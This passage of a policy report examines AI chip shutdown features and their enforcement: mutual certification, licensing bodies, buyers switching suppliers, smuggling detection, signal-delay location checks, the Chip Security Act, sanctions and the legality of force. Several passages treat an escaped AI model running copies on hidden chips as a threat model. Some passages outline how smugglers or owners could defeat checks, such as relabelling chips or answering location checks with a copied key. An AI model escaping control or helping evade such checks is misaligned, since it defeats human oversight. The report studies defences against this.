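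**Mutual recognition of certificates.** Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than 30 countries accept each other's security certificates for computer products. Since 2014, automatic recognition has mostly covered only basic levels of testing, and China is not a member. This is a discouraging precedent for chips, because a shutdown feature needs the most demanding tests. Countries could still accept each other's results for simple tests, such as measuring how long a chip runs without a licence, while each does its own search for hidden keys. The trade rules encourage such agreements. Under those rules, a safety or security rule is also presumed to be no stricter than necessary if it follows an international standard, so agreeing on a standard would protect the law from legal challenge.

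A neutral body could issue licences to everyone, but it would be subject to the laws of whichever country hosted it. The payment-messaging network SWIFT serves banks worldwide from Belgium, but it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022 because EU law required it to. A body that appears neutral could also be under one side's control. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, secretly belonged to American and West German intelligence for decades. A neutral licensing body would therefore need staff from rival countries and legal immunity in its host country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has worked out in detail how several jurisdictions could share the power to disable chips.

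National keys are the best of these options because they address both governments' main objection, and shared tests could reduce the cost. Like a treaty, national keys would not stop a government from running a dangerous model itself.

### Would buyers switch to Chinese chips?

The commercial argument against a shutdown feature is that buyers will choose chips without one. CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concern about American control through its software. The aircraft has no kill switch, according to Kellerman, but its owners depend on American updates and data. A chip with a real switch could worry buyers more. CSIS expects Chinese, European and Israeli suppliers to benefit.

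Nvidia has already lost much of the Chinese market. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite figures from the research company IDC for the first half of 2026:

| Maker | AI chips shipped in China | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up from just over 300,000 |

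Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts Chinese makers' combined share above half. Nvidia's losses show how quickly customers can change suppliers when governments push them, but they are little evidence of whether a shutdown feature would drive customers away. Nvidia's chips did not have one, and American export controls and Beijing's import limits are enough to explain the change.

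Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Rumours about backdoors evidently did not deter these buyers. A confirmed shutdown switch under American control would be a greater risk, so the high prices are only weak evidence that they would accept chips with one.

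Most buyers outside China can get few Chinese chips. In a report to the US government, Nvidia warned that Huawei would have "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", according to The Wire China. Nvidia did not say in the report when this would happen, or discuss how much weaker Huawei's chips are. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has since said that the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, though it may supply limited numbers to countries with an urgent need, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders, and that its AI chips should bring in about $12 billion in 2026.

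This shortage may not last until the feature is ready. If a requirement begins 30 months after a design passes its tests, the first compliant chips will reach shops in 2029 at the earliest. Huawei plans to make each chip more powerful and connect far more of them together, according to Epoch AI, though Nvidia is improving its chips too. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up. Even if he is right, a buyer who mainly wants to run finished models may be satisfied with a weaker chip.

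Supporters of the feature reply that a shared standard would remove the disadvantage. Suppose a fifth of a chip maker's customers would switch to a rival if they could buy a chip without the feature. If the countries that require the feature account for half of the maker's sales, it loses a fifth of the other half, or 10% of its total sales. If they account for 90%, it loses 2%. Huawei would also have to build in the feature to sell in those countries.

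The reply is sound as long as the standard does not give one country control over the shutdown feature in every country's chips. An Indian company has little reason to reject an Nvidia chip that only India's own authoriser can stop, and some reason to prefer it to a chip whose maker merely promises that it has no hidden switch. But if China did not join the standard, Huawei could still sell chips without the feature in China and in every other country that had not joined.

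## Detecting violations and acting against countries outside the agreement

If some countries keep selling chips without the shutdown feature, the countries that require it will have to find those chips at their borders and in their data centres. Officials can check chips at several points, under different legal powers, but a determined violator can get past any single check.

### From the factory to the data centre

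| Point | Who can check | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The regulator that certifies the chip | A missing or weak feature | Changes the factory makes later |
| Factory | The local government, or inspectors under a treaty | Chips that differ from the approved design | Production that the factory hides |
| Border | Customs officers | Uncertified models | Chips with false labels |
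| Registration | The national regulator | Serial numbers with no known owner | Chips that nobody registers |
| Location | The maker or regulator, if a law or contract makes the owner take part | Chips in the wrong country | Chips that are offline or in storage |
| Electricity | The grid company or energy regulator | Large undeclared data centres | Small clusters |
| Site | Inspectors with a warrant or, abroad, the host government's consent | Missing, extra or altered chips | Sites that nobody suspects |
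| Tip-offs | The regulator or prosecutors | Secret sites and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

The factory is the best place to check because few factories make advanced chips, but most of them are in Taiwan. The United States uses its export controls to make foreign factories check their customers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a factory or packaging company must get an export licence if it lacks attestations from approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US officials presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips, and that a November rule made this presumption harder to rebut.

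A shutdown law could treat any large advanced chip as a covered device until its designer proves otherwise. This would work only if the manufacturer knew who the real customer was. Huawei allegedly used front companies to order chips from TSMC, two million of them according to CSIS.

Customs officers have a similar problem. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling route to Transformer. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports GPUs legally, so customs officers there would find nothing wrong. The company then relabels the GPUs, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

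Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The trade minister said that some tenants had imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls the plan unlikely to catch smugglers, because chips vary in power use and the plan has no physical audits.

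Electricity data is more useful for finding training sites than for finding copies of an escaped model. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s draw seven megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid company. Sixteen H100s, enough to run one copy of a terabyte-sized model, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

The Malaysian register would also have gaps. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the register would cover only GPUs under US export controls, which would leave out Huawei's chips. An analyst quoted in the article says that companies that rent out data centre space may not know who uses the machines inside.

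Site inspections work best when the owner does not expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill on tracking exported chips provides for "periodic" rather than surprise audits, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. IAPS suggests combining methods, for example by using automatic location checks to decide which sites to visit.

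Whistleblowers can reveal unregistered sites. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, passed the US Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). If a similar scheme for hidden chips paid 5% of their value, an employee who revealed a site with 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each would earn $15 million. That might persuade an engineer at a smuggling company, but it would be less likely to persuade one whose own government runs the site.

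### How many chips to test

A laboratory can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a share *p* of the chips is non-compliant and the laboratory tests *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fraction *p* of chips is non-compliant, the chance of finding at least one violation in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 1% of chips are non-compliant, 299 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

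| Non-compliant share | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. The test's ability to detect altered chips matters more. If the laboratory recognises only 80% of them, it needs 373 tests instead of 299. The laboratory also has to choose the chips itself, because a dishonest factory would hand over unaltered ones.

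This method cannot find chips at hidden sites. In the invented country with 200,000 old chips, owners hid 5,800, or 2.9%. Inspectors can draw only from the register, which omits the hidden chips, so they would find none of them even if they tested every chip on it. If they could draw from all 200,000 chips, 299 tests would almost certainly find a hidden one.

Sampling sites is also much less efficient when all the unlawful chips are at one site. Malaysia has 55 data centre projects in operation. If one of them hid unlawful chips, an inspector who visited 11 at random would have a 20% chance of visiting that one, and would need to visit 53 to have at least a 95% chance.

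### Checking location by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track chips, because the signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and owners can fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
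2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × total time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply six milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, in case the owner had a faster link. This would raise the limit to 900 kilometres, which still rules out Hong Kong.

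An owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. However, a slow answer does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be busy. An owner who copied the chip's secret key could also answer from a server in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. The method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the US tracking bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That would require an answer in under a millisecond, so there would have to be a landmark close to the data centre. Showing that a chip is not in China takes much less precision.

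Cost is a weak objection to location verification. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Industry groups want proof that it works worldwide, which the demonstration did not provide. Detection is also harder when a chip's owner is trying to cheat than when the owner cooperates.

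A larger trial of chip location checks may be coming. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses signal delay and other server data to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia shipped almost seven times as many AI chips in China alone in the first half of 2026.

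TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and that the number of GPUs covered does not show how well the system detects diversion. The software cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only for the two generations after the H100's. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

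A chip found in the wrong country can keep running unless it needs a usage licence that the authoriser can refuse to renew.

### What chip smuggling says about enforcement

US export controls are the best available test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. This was the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values that many chips at $5–7 billion.

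The range, from 10,000 to 140,000 chips, is so wide that it is itself a sign of weak enforcement. If all the chips were as capable as an H100, 10,000 could run 625 copies of a terabyte-sized model, and 140,000 could run 8,750. In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That argument applies better to China's ability to train models than to the danger of an escaped model, which needs very few chips.

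In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the allegation is true, a regulator that relied on the seller's assurances would have missed the diversion. People who profit from a chip sale should therefore not be responsible for certifying that the chips reached the right customer.

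The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in 2024. By the central estimate, the chips smuggled that year were worth at least 26 times as much. The tracking bill would add little to the bureau's resources. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for Congress, CBO expects the bill to require ten more employees and cost a total of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would have to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, which would leave little time to visit data centres.

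The export-control record is a worse guide to what would happen with chips that have expiring licences than with old chips or new chips from countries that do not require the feature. A smuggler who could not renew a chip's licence would have little use for the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill on chip tracking, is the closest to becoming law of the US proposals for controls on AI chips. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have required licensed exporters to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with.

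That version also ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. This is the closest any version comes to a shutdown feature. The bill would have allowed the commerce secretary to require additional mechanisms after the study.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a milder version for the House defence bill in June 2026. Under the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), the secretary would have a year to require a way of verifying whether exported data-centre chips had reached forbidden destinations. Site audits, attestations from trusted companies or signal delay could all qualify. The secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and user, and could waive the rules if they hurt American competitiveness too much. This version omits the study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

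The bill does not ban kill switches, although supporters say it does. It provides only that nothing in it may be read as directing the secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) Another clause preserves the secretary's powers under other laws, but does not settle whether those powers would be enough to require a kill switch.

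The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States or require physical changes to hardware for location verification. A shutdown law would need its own provisions on both.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Both could be right, because a committee can hold a voice vote and then a recorded one. Neither mentions opposition.

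By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

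Infobae reports that Foster's next bill, planned for 2027, would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced processors and requiring each processor to verify its licence before connecting. This sounds much closer to a shutdown feature, though he has not published a text.

### Pressure without force

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a country without its consent. Members of an agreement can still refuse to trade with a country that has not joined, as long as doing so breaks no other agreement.

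The mildest measure is to deny the country chips and the machines that make them. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press American allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. An earlier text from the House Rules Committee (2026) called for a presumption that allies would refuse to supply important chip factories, and for a licence requirement to service the factories' machines.

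Refusing to service a country's machines can hurt it more than refusing to sell it new ones, because it affects equipment the country already has. Keeping allies united on this is also hard. Eastland reports that one version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing existing machines, but that the final version only requires them to ask for permission.

Members can also deny a country access to computing power abroad. A US rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) for data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they share work, and can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, enough to run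 47 copies of a terabyte-sized model, so a coalition worried about an escaped model would need a much lower limit.

Sanctions punish a country or its companies more broadly. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or adding organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. The UN Security Council can also make sanctions binding on every UN member. Binding UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but a data centre depends more than a weapons programme does on a steady supply of foreign parts.

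Countermeasures are more serious because they would normally be unlawful. For example, one state might suspend a trade agreement because another has broken a promise. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001, including that countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. A country does not break international law just by staying outside a treaty, so countermeasures are mainly for use against members that violate it.

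There may be an exception if a country knowingly lets an escaped model attack other countries from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A coalition should therefore send its evidence to the country's government quickly, so that the government cannot later claim ignorance.

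### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. There are two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is imminent. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, unless a permanent member vetoes it.

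Attacking a data centre because it might one day produce a dangerous AI system does not fit the self-defence exception well. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and argued that it was defending itself against a future weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The self-defence argument for attacking a data centre would be stronger if an AI system there were already causing destruction comparable to a military attack.

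A treaty cannot create a new exception to the UN Charter's ban on force for its members to use against outsiders, because the Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Members also cannot lawfully force a country to join, because the Vienna Convention voids any treaty a state agreed to under an unlawful threat of force.

### A coalition backed by threats

MIRI thinks an agreement does not need every country at the start, as long as the United States and China lead it. If every country that makes advanced chips or the machines that print them joined, the others could get little new hardware, though they would still have their old chips.

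MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, went further in *Time* magazine in 2023, arguing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and should be less afraid of a war between nations than of a violation of the ban. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, would allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, even against countries that had not joined.

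Critics object that a military strike on a country outside the agreement could start the war it is meant to prevent. A nuclear-armed country might retaliate, or might strike first if it thought an attack was coming. The evidence could also be wrong, as it was when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Even a successful strike can backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme.

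Yudkowsky replies that the force would be lawful and predictable, so any government could avoid it by not building the data centre. If governments believe the threat, nobody has to carry it out. He also considers even a nuclear war less terrible than human extinction, but this is a strong reply only for people who think a violation would probably cause extinction.

The disagreement depends on how much threats reduce violations, how often strikes lead to war, and how often the coalition would strike by mistake. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of building a forbidden data centre, and a threat of force cuts this to 2%. If the coalition always strikes such a data centre, and 30% of strikes lead to war, these justified strikes create a 0.6% chance of war. A 5% chance that the coalition bombs a lawful data centre by mistake adds about 1.5 percentage points, so mistakes are the greater danger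 in this example.

Mistakes are also likely, because a building full of accelerators looks similar from outside whether it is used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model. A coalition would need inspections or very good intelligence to make its threats both credible and safe. Threats are least useful against nuclear-armed countries, which are among the most able to build advanced AI, so persuading them to join is much more important than planning how to attack them. A treaty should not commit its members to automatic strikes.

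### Signs that enforcement is weakening

Chip prices may be the earliest sign of smuggling. H200 server prices have tripled in mainland China, which suggests that buyers there cannot get enough chips but also makes smuggling more profitable. If the gap between Chinese and foreign prices shrinks while demand and the law stay the same, more chips are probably being smuggled in.

The regulator should compare the prices of equally fast chips with and without the shutdown feature. A higher price for chips without it would mean that some buyers are willing to pay to escape the law. If that premium suddenly disappeared, someone might have found a cheap way to disable the feature on new chips.

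Electricity use can reveal undeclared chips at a known site. The 5,000 H100s declared at a data centre, for example, should draw about 3.5 megawatts. If the site draws seven, the rest may be powering cooling and other equipment, or thousands of undeclared chips. A sudden rise in demand with no new registrations is more suspicious than a high level that has not changed for years.

Missing serial numbers are the most direct sign of a violation. At a 9% annual failure rate, the invented country's 194,200 registered chips should produce about 17,500 failures in the first year. If owners report 25,000, the other 7,500 chips may have been sold secretly. That many chips could run about 470 copies of a terabyte-sized model. The approved recyclers' records would show how many of the chips had really failed.
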